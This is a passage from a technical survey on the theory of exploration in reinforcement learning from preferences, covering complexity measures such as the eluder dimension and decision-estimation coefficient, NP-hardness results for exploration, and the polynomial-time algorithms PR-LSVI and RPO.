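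The penalty for moving away from a reference policy can also make a hard problem matter little. In the upright-bump example, suppose the reference policy chooses directions uniformly from the sphere. At $\beta=0.01$, the optimal regularized policy raises the probability of the best direction by a factor of at most $e^{2.5}$, about 12. Since the bump covers one forty-billionth of the sphere, the optimal policy is practically the same as the reference policy, and a learner that never finds the bump loses almost nothing.

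The bounds for this objective don't reflect that. *The Tilted Sampling Problem* (Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh, 2026) shows that regret under KL regularization depends on the squares of the confidence widths, so in standard models it grows like $\log T$ instead of $\sqrt T$ when $\beta$ is fixed. But the width at an untried direction is still 1/40, and there are billions of untried directions, so for billions of rounds the bound allows an average shortfall as large as the bump.

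However, the eluder dimension isn't always too pessimistic. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reviews cases where its guarantees are too loose, but also cites two 2024 works where it plays a fundamental role, in the study of contextual bandits and bounds that improve when the rewards have little noise.

### Giving up on the global optimum

Dong and colleagues also show that optimism can be very wasteful when the truth is simple. Their rewards have a linear part and a possible bump:

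$$\tfrac1{64}\langle\theta_1,a\rangle+\alpha\max\big(\langle\theta_2,a\rangle-\tfrac{31}{32},\;0\big).$$

The true $\alpha$ is 0, so the reward is linear and its maximum is 1/64. But a bump could add 1/32, so an optimistic learner keeps checking directions where there might be one. Each check rules out only an exponentially small share of the possible bumps, so the learner needs exponentially many rounds to settle on the linear optimum.

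I don't think optimism alone causes this, since any learner that is guaranteed to find the global optimum of every function in this class also has to look for bumps.

Dong and colleagues drop that guarantee and instead look for a local maximum, an action that no small change improves by much. Their algorithm, ViOlin, fits a model that predicts the reward and its slope and curvature at the previous action, then takes the action with the highest predicted reward. If the slope at the previous action is $g$ and the curvature is at most $\zeta$, each step raises the reward by at least $g^2/(2\zeta)$, minus the model's errors. With a slope of 0.1 and $\zeta=1$, this minimum increase is 0.005 before subtracting errors, so a reward between 0 and 1 can rise this way at most 200 times.

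For two-layer networks, the regret against a local maximum is of order $T^{3/4}/\epsilon^2$, where $\epsilon$ is the precision of the local maximum, and it depends only logarithmically on the number of inputs. The bound uses the sequential Rademacher complexity instead of the eluder dimension. This complexity measures how well the class can fit random signs that arrive one at a time, and it is polynomial for two-layer networks.

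Reaching a local maximum can be a very weak goal. In the bump problem, the reward is flat almost everywhere, so almost every action counts as a local maximum, and a learner can satisfy the guarantee without ever finding the bump. ViOlin also estimates slopes from tiny differences between exact rewards, and noisy human comparisons can't provide exact rewards.

### Measures that replace or refine the eluder dimension

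**The decision-estimation coefficient (DEC).** Foster and colleagues introduced this measure to describe how hard a problem is for the best possible algorithm. Suppose the learner has an estimate $\hat g$ of the reward function. In the version for squared error, which Qin and Zhang (2026), in *Taming the Monster Every Context*, use, the coefficient is

$$\mathrm{dec}_\gamma=\min_p\max_{g}\;\mathbb E_{a\sim p}\Big[\max_{a'}g(a')-g(a)-\gamma\big(\hat g(a)-g(a)\big)^2\Big].$$

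The learner chooses a distribution $p$ over actions, and the true function $g$ is then the worst one in the class for that choice. The first two terms are the regret. The last term reduces the total when the learner's actions expose errors in its estimate. If the coefficient is small, then in each round the learner either has low regret or learns a lot about $g$. Regret over $T$ rounds is at most $T\,\mathrm{dec}_\gamma$ plus $\gamma$ times the total estimation error. For a finite class, that error is about the logarithm of the class's size. With $d$ linear features the coefficient is of order $d/\gamma$, and the best choice of $\gamma$ gives regret of order $\sqrt{dT\log|\mathcal F|}$.

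A small eluder dimension implies a small decision-estimation coefficient (DEC), but the reverse fails for concave rewards. Unlike the eluder dimension, the DEC also gives lower bounds that hold for every algorithm. Its upper and lower bounds don't match, however. For linear rewards, the lower bound is of order $\sqrt{dT}$, while the best possible regret is of order $d\sqrt T$. *Tight Guarantees for Interactive Decision Making with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient* (2023) tightens both bounds but leaves the gap from estimation error.

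**Coverability.** Xie, Foster and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning*, measure the environment and the policies instead of the function class. Let $d_h^\pi(s,a)$ be the probability that policy $\pi$ reaches state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $h$. The coverability coefficient is

$$C_{\text{cov}}=\min_{\mu}\max_{\pi,h,s,a}\frac{d_h^\pi(s,a)}{\mu_h(s,a)}.$$

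The coverability coefficient $C_{\text{cov}}$ is small if a single data distribution $\mu$ gives reasonable weight to everything any of the policies is likely to do. The learner doesn't need to know $\mu$. Xie and colleagues proved that GOLF has regret of order $H\sqrt{C_{\text{cov}}T\log|\mathcal F|}$, up to logarithmic factors, under the same kind of closure condition as before. In a video game with a huge number of screens but few underlying situations, the coefficient depends on the number of situations.

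*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends coverability to learning from only the outcome of a whole trajectory. It criticizes some earlier RLHF bounds for depending on coverability over trajectories, which can be far larger than coverability over states. For language models the two are the same, because the state already contains all the text so far.

**The sequential extrapolation coefficient (SEC).** Xie and colleagues also found that the Bellman-eluder dimension doesn't fully capture coverability, and proposed a measure that covers both:

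$$\mathrm{SEC}=\max\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\big(\mathbb E_{d_t}[g_t]\big)^2}{\max\big(1,\;\sum_{i<t}\mathbb E_{d_i}[g_t^2]\big)}.$$

Here $g_t$ is the error of some candidate function (in problems with several steps, its Bellman residual), $d_t$ is the distribution of states and actions under some policy, and the maximum is over all sequences of both. A term is large if the candidate's error is large now but was small on all the earlier data. The eluder dimension counts how often this happens at a chosen precision, while the SEC adds up the sizes of the errors. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (2026) adapts the SEC to preferences, with a prompt and two responses as the input.

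**The decoupling coefficient.** This measure comes from the analysis of a variant of Thompson sampling that favors functions with a high maximum reward, in *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Let $a_f$ be the best action under $f$. The coefficient is the smallest $K$ such that, for every distribution over functions,

$$\mathbb E_f\big[f(a_f)-f^*(a_f)\big]\le\sqrt{K\;\mathbb E_{f,f'}\big[(f(a_{f'})-f^*(a_{f'}))^2\big]},$$

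where $f$ and $f'$ are independent draws. The left side is the average amount by which a function overestimates the reward of its own best action. On the right, the function and the action come from separate draws, which is the kind of error that fitting past data can control. *Variance-Aware Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits* (2025) bounds a generalized version by a generalized eluder dimension, and shows that it is of order $d$ for linear rewards, up to logarithms.

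The bumps are a useful test of these four measures. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the learner can choose only among the ten billion directions. With upright bumps, coverability and the decoupling coefficient are both ten billion, and the SEC is at least six million over a long enough run. The DEC stays close to 1/40, the full height of a bump, until $\gamma$ is in the billions. These values are large, as they should be for a hard problem. With upside-down bumps, every function has a best action among the same two directions. If the policies use only those two, coverability is 2, the decoupling coefficient is at most 2, the SEC is of order $\log T$ and the DEC is of order $1/\gamma$. The eluder dimension over all the directions, however, is still ten billion.

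*A Unified Model and Dimension for Interactive Estimation* (2023) proposes a refinement that helps less, the dissimilarity dimension. It never exceeds the eluder dimension, but it must still be exponential for ReLU rewards, because a small value would imply an algorithm that cannot exist.

### What is known about realistic networks

None of these works proves a small bound on the eluder dimension of a deep network whose weights can all vary. If the network can produce bumps and the learner can choose any input, no such bound is possible. A positive result therefore requires restricting the environment, the policies, the network or the goal.

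Coverability is the only one of the four measures that doesn't directly depend on the network's architecture. But for a language model it is small only if the set of policies is limited. If the set includes, for each of the $10^{470}$ responses of 100 tokens, a policy that always gives that response, coverability is $10^{470}$. It is much smaller if every policy stays close to a common reference policy, since the reference policy can serve as $\mu$.

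Qin and Zhang's setting allows part of the reward model to be an arbitrary network. The reward is a link function applied to $\langle\phi(x,a),\theta(x)\rangle$, where $\phi$ is a known list of $d$ features and $\theta(x)$ is a list of weights that can depend on the prompt $x$ in any way, so a deep network could compute them. The eluder dimension over all prompts can be huge, because knowing the weights for one prompt may not help in learning those for another. But for each single prompt, the DEC is only of order $d/\gamma$, as long as the link function is never too flat. The setting still requires the reward for each prompt to be linear in the known features before the link function is applied.

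Another option is to freeze the pretrained network and train only a linear function of its last layer. With $d = 4{,}096$ frozen features, the eluder dimension at precision 0.01 is between about 29,000 and 143,000 if all feature vectors up to length 1 can occur, which is far smaller than $10^{2048}$. But a regret bound of order $d\sqrt T$ becomes informative only after about $d^2$ rounds, or 17 million. The true reward must also be a linear function of the frozen features.

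A less restrictive version lets all the weights change, but only slightly. The network is then approximately linear in these changes, and its features are the derivatives of the output with respect to each weight. This is called the neural tangent kernel approximation. There are now as many features as weights, which may be billions, but the eluder dimension depends on how many directions the inputs' feature vectors effectively span. Li and colleagues cite a result that for such kernel classes the eluder dimension is equivalent to the information gain, a measure of how much a given number of noisy observations can reveal about the function.

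Information gain can be small when a few directions account for most of the variation between inputs, but it isn't always small. Dong and colleagues discuss NeuralUCB, an optimistic algorithm based on this approximation. Its guarantee for continuous actions depends on a similar effective dimension, which they argue must be exponential for the bump problem because every algorithm needs exponentially many samples to solve it. The approximation fails once fine-tuning changes the weights enough to change the features.

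Recent work still mostly evaluates these measures for linear classes. *High-Probability Regret Bounds for Feel-Good Thompson Sampling* (October 2026) uses two decoupling coefficients, one for a single round and one for a whole sequence of functions, and evaluates both for linear rewards.

Even with a perfect measure of exploration, the bound would still depend on the covering number $N$. For a network with 8 billion weights, counting parameters gives an estimate of about 37 billion for $\log N$ at precision 0.01, so a bound of the form $\sqrt{d\,T\log N}$ gives no useful guarantee until there are at least 37 billion rounds. Estimates based on the size of the weights instead of their number can be much smaller, as in Dong and colleagues' result for two-layer networks.

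## Why can the algorithms behind the bounds not be run?

For neural networks, the regret bounds are often too large to be useful. But even when a bound is small, there may be no practical way to run the algorithm that achieves it. This happens even in a tiny problem with 10 states, 2 actions and 10 steps. The hidden reward consists of 200 numbers, one for each combination of step, state and action. The reward of a trajectory is therefore a linear function of 200 known features, and the eluder dimension is of order 200, up to a logarithmic factor.

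If we knew the rewards and the transition probabilities, a computer could find the best policy almost instantly by dynamic programming, using about 2,000 multiplications. Dynamic programming starts at the last step and picks the action with the higher reward in each state. It then moves back one step at a time and scores each action by its immediate reward plus the average value of the next state.

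A learner that observes a reward at every step can explore by adding a bonus to the reward of each rarely tried action and running dynamic programming on the totals. Mhammedi, Rakhlin and Okolo (2026), in *End-to-End Efficient RL for Linear Bellman Complete MDPs with Deterministic Transitions*, call this local optimism and contrast it with global optimism, which searches a whole confidence set for the most favorable function. This search is a complicated nonconvex problem that the learner has to solve in every round, and they describe it as intractable even in the linear case.

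PbOP also relies on global searches. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it is "computationally inefficient due to non-Markovian feedback", meaning that the feedback depends on the whole trajectory, not just the current state and action.

### The cost of each step

PbOP begins each episode by fitting its two models. Fitting linear preferences by least squares means solving 200 equations in 200 unknowns, which is routine. For a neural network, gradient descent usually finds a good fit but is not guaranteed to.

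The transition model is harder to handle, because PbOP has to find the function $V$ for which the remaining models' predictions differ most. For a table of transition probabilities and a fixed $V$, finding the largest difference is a convex problem that standard software can solve. Some $V$ that equals 0 or 1 in every state always gives the largest difference, so a direct search can check only those functions. For each state and action, that means 1,024 candidates with 10 states and about $10^{15}$ with 50.

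PbOP also needs the preference bonus, the width of its confidence set at a pair of trajectories. For linear functions there is a formula. If $x$ is the difference between the features of the two trajectories and $A$ is the sum of $xx^\top$ over past comparisons, the bonus is

$$2\sqrt{\beta\,x^\top A^{-1}x},$$

ignoring the requirement that probabilities lie between 0 and 1. For a neural network, the computer has to push two copies of the network apart at one input while keeping both close to the fit on all past data. Gradient methods may stop before they find the largest disagreement. The bonus is then too small, and the regret guarantee no longer holds.

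The main obstacle to running PbOP is the number of policies. A deterministic policy for the small problem makes one of two choices in each of 10 states at each of 10 steps, so there are $2^{100}$ such policies. A computer that checked a billion of them per second would need about 40 trillion years. PbOP also has to test each policy against every other one, and it allows policies that remember everything that has happened in the episode. There are far too many pairs of trajectories to compute all the bonuses in advance, but PbOP could estimate the average bonus for two given policies by simulating trajectories from its fitted model.

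| What there is to search in the small problem | Number |
|---|---|
| Trajectories | $10^{13}$ |
| Pairs of trajectories | $5\times10^{25}$ |
| Deterministic policies without memory | $2^{100}\approx10^{30}$ |
| Pairs of such policies | about $10^{60}$ |
| Deterministic policies with memory | a number with 1.6 trillion digits |

We already know a language model's transitions, so the algorithms don't need the steps that deal with them. A deterministic policy for a single prompt is a response, but there are about $10^{470}$ responses of 100 tokens and $10^{940}$ ordered pairs of them. Dynamic programming doesn't help, because it has to visit every state and each partial text is a separate state.

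Dynamic programming quickly finds the best of the $2^{100}$ policies when the rewards are known, so a large number of policies doesn't by itself make the search impossible. Wu and Sun argue that preference algorithms can't use this kind of shortcut because the feedback is about whole trajectories and because it compares them in pairs.

### Feedback on whole trajectories

Suppose a trajectory of two steps has a total reward of 1. As Wu and Sun point out, the steps could have earned 1 and 0, or ½ each. A learner that receives only totals or comparisons therefore can't determine the reward for each step, which standard algorithms need. The alternative is to keep every reward function that fits the feedback on whole trajectories. According to Wu and Sun, searching this set takes time at least exponential in the episode length.

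An example shows why dynamic programming fails. In a two-step episode, the learner goes left or right at each step, and the state never changes. The learner has compared left-left with right-right so often that it knows the difference between their rewards, but it has made no other comparisons. With left-left as the opponent, the bonus should be 0 for left-left and right-right, and a positive number, say 1, for left-right and right-left.

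Dynamic programming requires this bonus to be the sum of one number for the first action and one for the second. If it were, the bonuses for left-left and right-right would have the same total as those for left-right and right-left, because each pair of sequences uses each of the four numbers once. The totals are 0 and 2, so the bonus can't be split this way. Whether going right at the second step is informative depends on the learner's first action. A planner could treat each history as a separate state, but the small problem has more than five trillion histories.

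Efroni, Merlis and Mannor met the same obstacle in an easier setting in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (2020). Their learner observes the total reward of each trajectory, the states and actions fit in a table, and in the simplest case the transitions are known. The value of a policy is then linear in the expected number of times it takes each action in each state, so maximizing the value alone is a linear program. Adding the optimistic bonus, which is a norm of the vector of expected visits, makes the objective convex, and Efroni and colleagues call maximizing it computationally intractable.

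A convex function is easy to minimize because going downhill always leads to the lowest point, but going uphill may not lead to the highest. For example, if we maximize $x^2$ between −1 and 2 by climbing from −0.5, we stop at −1, where the value is 1, and miss the maximum of 4 at 2. In the policy problem, the maximum is at a corner of the set of possible visit vectors. Each corner corresponds to a deterministic policy, and there can be exponentially many corners. Efroni and colleagues avoid the maximization by drawing the reward function at random.

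Another complication is that the best policy may need a memory. Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2021), in *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, study a learner that finds out only whether each episode was a success. The probability of success is the logistic function of a total score. Suppose the learner reaches the last decision with a score of either 3 or −3. It can then play safe and keep its score, or take a gamble that adds or subtracts 2 with equal probability:

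| Score so far | Chance of success if it plays safe | Chance of success if it gambles |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95% | 86% |
| −3 | 5% | 14% |

The best action depends on the score even if the state is otherwise the same. This also holds when the goal is to beat a fixed opponent under the Bradley-Terry model, because the chance of winning is also a logistic function of the total reward. If the rewards are known, a planner can handle this by including a rounded running total in the state. That doesn't work for the bonus, which depends on all the features of the trajectory, not just one total.

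Chatterji and colleagues concede that finding the optimistic policy may be difficult in general. They obtain an efficient algorithm by replacing the trajectory's bonus with a sum of bonuses for its steps, which makes step-by-step planning possible again. To do this, they assume that the features at different steps are orthogonal and that, for every direction in feature space, some policy explores it to at least a minimum extent. Wu and Sun object that the second assumption is restrictive and can fail even in a small tabular problem, for example when no policy can reach one of the states.

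### Feedback on pairs

An algorithm that learns from comparisons also has to choose two policies together. Some earlier algorithms look for the pair whose average features are furthest apart. A shortcut is to fix one policy, find the best partner for it, then fix the partner and repeat, but this can stop at a pair that isn't the furthest apart.

Suppose four policies have average features at (0, 0), (10, 0), (5, 6) and (5, −6). If we start from the policy at (0, 0), the furthest one is at (10, 0), at a distance of 10. The furthest from there is the one at (0, 0), so the search stops and misses the other two policies, which are 12 apart. We could find them by checking all six pairs, but checking every pair is infeasible with $2^{100}$ policies. Even one step of the shortcut, finding the policy furthest from a fixed one, also requires maximizing a convex function.

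PbOP must also restrict its choice to policies that no other policy clearly beats. Checking whether a policy qualifies requires searching all policies for its strongest opponent, so each candidate pair requires two more searches.

### Preferences that are known but still intractable

When preferences can depend on the trajectory in any way, the problem can be intractable even if there is nothing left to learn. Take a logical formula with 100 true-or-false variables. An episode has 100 steps and only one state, and the action at step $i$ sets variable $i$. People always prefer a trajectory that makes the formula true to one that doesn't, and are indifferent otherwise.

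Suppose the learner knows this preference function exactly. The function class then has one member, its eluder dimension is 0, and the learner needs no comparisons. But to find the best policy, the learner still has to find values that make the formula true. This is the satisfiability problem, which is NP-hard, so a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every problem whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Most complexity theorists believe that no such method exists (the conjecture that P ≠ NP).

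A small eluder dimension therefore doesn't guarantee efficient computation. However, the example relies on preferences that depend on the whole trajectory in a complicated way. If each step instead adds its own reward to the total, dynamic programming can find the policy with the highest reward once we know the rewards. The difficulty must then come from exploration, and perhaps a better algorithm could explore without the slow searches.

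### Is a cleverer algorithm possible?

*On Oracle-Efficient PAC RL with Rich Observations* (Dann, Agarwal and colleagues, 2018) studied OLIVE, then the only algorithm known to need polynomially many samples in a broad class of problems with observed rewards. Like GOLF, OLIVE discards candidates that fit past data badly and follows the remaining one with the highest predicted reward. Each candidate consists of a value function and a policy, and OLIVE keeps it only if its Bellman residuals average close to zero on each past data set.

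Dann and colleagues proved that choosing OLIVE's next candidate is NP-hard, even for small tables of states and actions and even if the algorithm knows every average exactly. This is partly because OLIVE has to choose the values and the policy jointly. A candidate can also pass an average test with errors that cancel, such as 0.2 too high in one state and 0.2 too low in another that is equally common, so the algorithm can't settle the states one at a time.

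It follows that the three oracles Dann and colleagues consider can't make OLIVE computationally efficient. One finds the policy with the lowest cost on given examples, one solves linear programs over value functions, and one does regression. In the tabular case, ordinary software can perform all three tasks in polynomial time. If OLIVE needed only polynomially many calls to these oracles, it would therefore solve an NP-hard problem in polynomial time, which is impossible if P ≠ NP.

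This result applies only to OLIVE. When the learner observes rewards, other algorithms explore small tabular problems efficiently with local bonuses, so the difficulty comes from OLIVE's method rather than the problem. Dann and colleagues say their theorem doesn't rule out efficient alternatives, and they provide one, VALOR, for problems with rich observations in which a small number of hidden states change deterministically.

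Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2022), in *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Reinforcement Learning*, proved a hardness result that applies to all algorithms. They consider problems with two actions, deterministic transitions, and optimal state and action values that are both linear in $d$ known features. The learner can ask for the reward, next state and features at any state, and must find a policy whose value is within 1/4 of the best. Earlier work had shown that a number of samples polynomial in $d$ is enough. Kane and colleagues proved that no randomized algorithm can solve these problems in time polynomial in $d$ with an error probability of 1/10, unless NP = RP. This would mean that randomized algorithms can solve satisfiability in polynomial time, which is widely believed to be false.

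Their proof hides a logical formula inside a reinforcement learning problem. Each clause of the formula requires at least one of three variables to have a particular value, and at most one assignment of values satisfies every clause. A state consists of an assignment and the number of steps taken so far. In each state, the learner gets the first clause that the assignment violates and picks one of its three variables to flip. At least one of the three must be wrong, so some action always brings the learner closer to the solution. (A small modification replaces the choice among three by two choices between two.)

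The only reward comes at the end of the episode, when the learner either finds the solution or runs out of time. The reward is then 1 with probability

$$\left(1-\frac{l+\text{distance to the solution}}{H+v}\right)^{r}$$

and 0 otherwise, where $l$ is the number of steps taken, $v$ is the number of variables and $r$ is a parameter of the construction. The distance is the number of wrong variables, which is linear in the unknown solution. Expanding the power gives a polynomial of degree $r$ in the solution, so the optimal value is a linear function of at most $2v^r$ features.

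With $v=100$ variables and $r=3$, the horizon $H$ is a million steps and there are at most two million features. A learner that flips the right variables finds the solution within 100 steps and gets the reward with probability at least 0.9997. A learner that runs out of time gets it with probability at most one in a trillion. In practice, a learner sees only zero rewards until it finds one assignment among $2^{100}$, and an algorithm that could do this fast would also solve satisfiability fast. To rule out algorithms whose running time is a higher power of $d$, Kane and colleagues choose a larger $r$. The number of features then grows like $v^r$, but the chance of getting the reward after running out of time shrinks much faster, roughly like $v^{-r^2}$.

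Later work strengthened the theorem. *Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Kane, Lovett and colleagues, 2023) proves a lower bound on running time that is exponential in the number of features and the horizon. The proof relies on the stronger conjecture that even randomized algorithms need exponential time to solve satisfiability. *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial $q^{\pi}$-Realizability* (2025) assumes that values are linear for a larger set of policies than just the optimal one, and shows that finding a policy within 0.05 of the best is still NP-hard.

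None of these results assumes the closure condition behind the bounds for GOLF, which is called linear Bellman completeness when the functions are linear. Under this condition, polynomially many samples are enough, but it is not known in general whether polynomial time is. Mhammedi and colleagues gave a polynomial-time algorithm for deterministic transitions, including problems with very many actions, as long as the learner can find the best action for given weights. For random transitions, they cite an algorithm from 2024 whose running time is exponential in the number of actions.

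### Exploration can be harder than prediction

Some hardness results in reinforcement learning hold only because supervised learning is already hard in theory. They are a poor guide to practice, where neural networks often learn to predict very well. *Exploration is Harder than Prediction* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2024) therefore asks whether exploration would still be hard if prediction were easy.

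In these problems, the learner receives complicated observations, such as images, that come from a small number of hidden states. Each observation determines the hidden state, but the learner doesn't know the decoding function, only a class $\Phi$ that contains it. The number of episodes the learner needs is polynomial in $\log|\Phi|$ and the size of the hidden problem. The matching prediction task is a regression problem in which the average label depends only on the hidden state, and the learner uses labeled observations to predict that average for new ones.

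Golowich and colleagues proved two theorems. One concerns reward-free exploration, in which the learner has to find policies that together reach every hidden state about as often as possible. For every constant $C$, there is a family of problems in which this takes at least $(HAS\log|\Phi|)^C$ times as long as regression, where $H$ is the horizon, $A$ is the number of actions and $S$ is the number of hidden states. The theorem assumes that a version of learning parities with noise, a standard cryptographic problem, is hard. In that problem, the solver has to identify a secret parity function from its values on random strings of bits, but almost half of these values are wrong.

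A simplified version of the construction shows how exploration can be harder than regression. Each observation contains a noisy parity to which the environment has added the hidden state, a single bit. In regression, the learner can use the label, which gives a hint about the hidden bit, to cancel it. Exploration has no labels, so the learner has to cancel the bit by combining two very noisy observations from the same episode. Suppose a parity is correct 51% of the time and a label 75% of the time. Combining a parity with a label gives a parity that is correct 50.5% of the time, while combining two parities gives one correct only 50.02% of the time. Detecting this smaller advantage over chance takes about 625 times as many samples. Under the cryptographic assumption, the computing time grows faster than any polynomial as the advantage shrinks.

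The other theorem covers learners that do observe rewards and can call a regression oracle. Assuming that a certain kind of strong encryption exists, there are problems in which the oracle has to be exponentially accurate or the learner needs exponential time, even though the optimal policy has a short description. In these problems, every fixed sequence of actions leads to the same distribution of hidden states. The learner can't produce labels that distinguish these states, so the oracle has nothing useful to predict.

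These problems are artificial, and Golowich and colleagues note that regression is enough if the learner starts with data that cover whatever any policy might do, if each episode has only one step, or if the hidden states change deterministically. They leave open what happens between these cases and their hard examples. A language model's response counts as a single step, but the one-step method explores by choosing actions uniformly at random, so with $10^{470}$ possible responses it would almost never find a good one.

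### What carries over to comparisons?

These theorems are all about learners that observe rewards or explore without them. Chen and colleagues connect them to preferences with a reduction in which a learner that observes only success or failure simulates comparisons, breaking ties with a coin flip. The simulation takes almost no computing time, so a fast algorithm for preferences would give a fast algorithm for success-or-failure feedback. A proof that no fast algorithm exists for success-or-failure feedback would therefore also rule one out for preferences.

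Kane and colleagues' 2022 problem already has this form, because its only reward is a success or failure at the end of the episode. Their theorem therefore holds for comparisons too. In the example with 100 variables, practically every comparison is a coin flip until one of the two trajectories reaches the solution. This remains true under the Bradley-Terry model. If the hidden reward is the probability of success, the rewards of two failed trajectories differ by at most one trillionth, so the preference probability is within that distance of ½.

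This hard problem also meets the conditions of PbOP's regret bound. The learner can look up the transitions, and the chance of success is a linear function of known features of the last state. The eluder dimension is therefore at most on the order of the number of features, up to logarithmic factors, so PbOP needs only polynomially many comparisons. For some classes with a small eluder dimension, then, polynomially many comparisons are enough, but no algorithm can process them in polynomial time unless NP = RP.

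Golowich and colleagues' theorem about regression oracles also applies to learning from preferences, because a learner that observes rewards totaling between 0 and 1 in each episode can label the episode a success with probability equal to that total, then create comparisons in the same way. Their theorem about reward-free exploration matters for preference algorithms that explore the whole environment before asking for any comparisons. Dann and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply, because it concerns a step that only OLIVE performs.

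These results do not show that every class with a small eluder dimension is hard. The theorems guarantee only that any fast algorithm fails on some problems in a family, and software solves many large formulas that come up in practice. Stronger assumptions can also exclude the hard cases. For example, if the transition probabilities themselves are linear in known features, randomized algorithms can learn from preferences in polynomial time.

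Restricting the task to text generation doesn't rule out these hard cases. In the two-action version of Kane and colleagues' problem, each episode is a string of choices between two options and the transitions are deterministic, so the task is the same kind as writing a response with a vocabulary of two tokens. However, the problem doesn't include a reference policy that is already better than chance at producing good responses. If a starting model wrote a correct solution once in a thousand attempts, a few thousand samples would almost certainly include one, and checking each sample against the formula would be easy.

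## Which algorithms with guarantees run in polynomial time?

The hardness results cover broad families of problems, so they may not apply to an algorithm that assumes more about the problem. Some algorithms restrict the rewards, the transitions or the number of actions, and others assume an oracle for the hardest computation. Wang and colleagues' interface, which turns comparisons into rewards, takes about as long as the reward-based algorithm it uses, so it runs in polynomial time only if that algorithm does.

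### Linear rewards and transitions

Wu and Sun's PR-LSVI (Preference-based and Randomized Least-Squares Value Iteration) was the first preference algorithm to combine polynomial running time with regret that grows more slowly than $T$. Before it, no algorithm had done this even for a small table of states and actions. It assumes a linear Markov decision process, in which the reward and the probability of each next state are both linear in $d$ known features of the state and action:

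$$r^*(s,a)=\langle\phi(s,a),\theta\rangle,\qquad P(s'\mid s,a)=\langle\phi(s,a),\mu(s')\rangle.$$

A table is a special case, with one feature for each combination. The small problem with 10 states, 2 actions and 10 steps has 200 features if the state includes the step number. Each round of PR-LSVI goes as follows:

1. Fit the reward weights to the comparisons so far by maximum likelihood.
2. Add Gaussian noise to the fitted weights, with covariance $\sigma^2\Sigma^{-1}$. Here $\Sigma$ is the identity matrix plus the sum of $xx^\top$ over past comparisons, and $x$ is the difference between the features of the two trajectories. The noise is therefore largest in directions that past comparisons say little about.
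3. Plan backwards from the last step. At each step, estimate future reward by least squares from past transitions, add noise for the uncertainty about transitions, and pick the action with the highest total.
4. Run the resulting policy and the policy from the previous round, once each.
5. Measure how much two reward functions drawn from the distribution in step 2 disagree, on average, about the difference in reward between the two trajectories. Ask for a comparison only if the disagreement exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$.

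An exploration bonus would make step 3 intractable, because the bonus generally isn't a sum of per-step terms. In the earlier example with two left-or-right choices, the learner has only compared left-left with right-right, so left-right and right-left are both unfamiliar.

Adding noise avoids this problem. Let $u$ be the advantage of left over right at the first step, and $v$ the same at the second. The comparisons determine $u+v$ but not $u-v$, so the noise adds a number $z$ to $u$ and subtracts almost the same number from $v$. If $z$ is positive, left-right gains about $z$ relative to left-left, and right-left loses about $z$. If $z$ is negative, right-left gains instead. Each draw favors only one of these two unfamiliar sequences, but over many rounds the learner tries both. Each draw assigns an ordinary reward to each step, so dynamic programming can find the best policy for it.

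The disadvantage is that noise makes the learner optimistic only some of the time. Wu and Sun prove that the learner is optimistic with at least a constant probability if the noise is large enough, which means its scale has to grow like $\sqrt d$ for rewards and like $d^2H^{3/2}$ for transitions. Noise this large can produce absurd estimates of future reward, so PR-LSVI replaces the estimate with the largest possible value wherever the features of a state and action are very unfamiliar.

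The proof also needs an opponent that doesn't depend on the current round's noise, and the previous policy meets this condition. Wu and Sun also see a practical advantage in using the previous policy, because two trajectories from the same policy become more alike as that policy becomes deterministic, and comparing them teaches the learner little.

The average disagreement in step 5 is about $1.13\,\sigma\sqrt{x^\top\Sigma^{-1}x}$, which contains the same norm that makes optimistic planning hard. But PR-LSVI only evaluates this norm for two trajectories it has already run, so it doesn't have to maximize it.

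### How many rounds and questions PR-LSVI needs

Up to constants and logarithms, Wu and Sun prove that

$$\text{Regret}_T\le\epsilon T\sqrt d+\gamma\,d^3H^{5/2}\sqrt T+\gamma^3d^{17/2}H^{11/2},\qquad \text{Queries}_T\le\frac{\gamma^4d^4}{\epsilon^2}.$$

Here $\gamma^2=\kappa+B^2$, where $\kappa$ is one over the smallest slope of the link function and $B$ limits the length of the reward weights.

The threshold $\epsilon$ trades regret against questions. A learner that ignores disagreements below $\epsilon$ may lose about that much in every round, while detecting a difference of $\epsilon$ takes about $1/\epsilon^2$ comparisons. If we set $\epsilon=T^{-b}$ for some $b$ up to ½, regret grows like $T^{1-b}$ and the number of questions like $T^{2b}$. For a million rounds, leaving out all other factors, this gives:

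| $b$ | Regret | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1/3 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1/4 | 32,000 | 1,000 |

No algorithm can improve on these powers of $T$ in the worst case. Wu and Sun take this lower bound from *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023), which proves it for problems with a single step.

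The powers of $d$ and $H$ are a much bigger problem. With $d=200$ and $H=10$, the last term of the regret bound is about $10^{25}$, even without $\gamma$. Regret can't exceed 20 per round, so the bound is uninformative for the first $6\times10^{23}$ rounds. PR-LSVI is easy to run, but its guarantee starts far too late to matter, and nobody can run PbOP, which has a reasonable bound. Wu and Sun think these powers may be loose.

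The flat ends of the logistic curve increase the number of rounds needed for a useful guarantee. If the total rewards of two trajectories can differ by as much as $H$, then $\kappa$ is about $e^H$, and the number of rounds needed is exponential in $H$, although the time per round is still polynomial.

PR-LSVI also doesn't suit generating text one token at a time. Each pair of a partial text and a next token leads to a different longer text, so the transitions are linear only if there are at least as many features as pairs. The number of pairs is astronomical for long responses.

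### Leaving the planning to an oracle

Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, assume a linear reward but allow any transitions. Their algorithm, RPO (Randomized Preference Optimization), fits the reward by maximum likelihood and adds Gaussian noise. It then gives the noisy reward to an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm and compares the resulting policy with the previous one. They assume that the ordinary algorithm can find a near-optimal policy for any linear reward in polynomial time.

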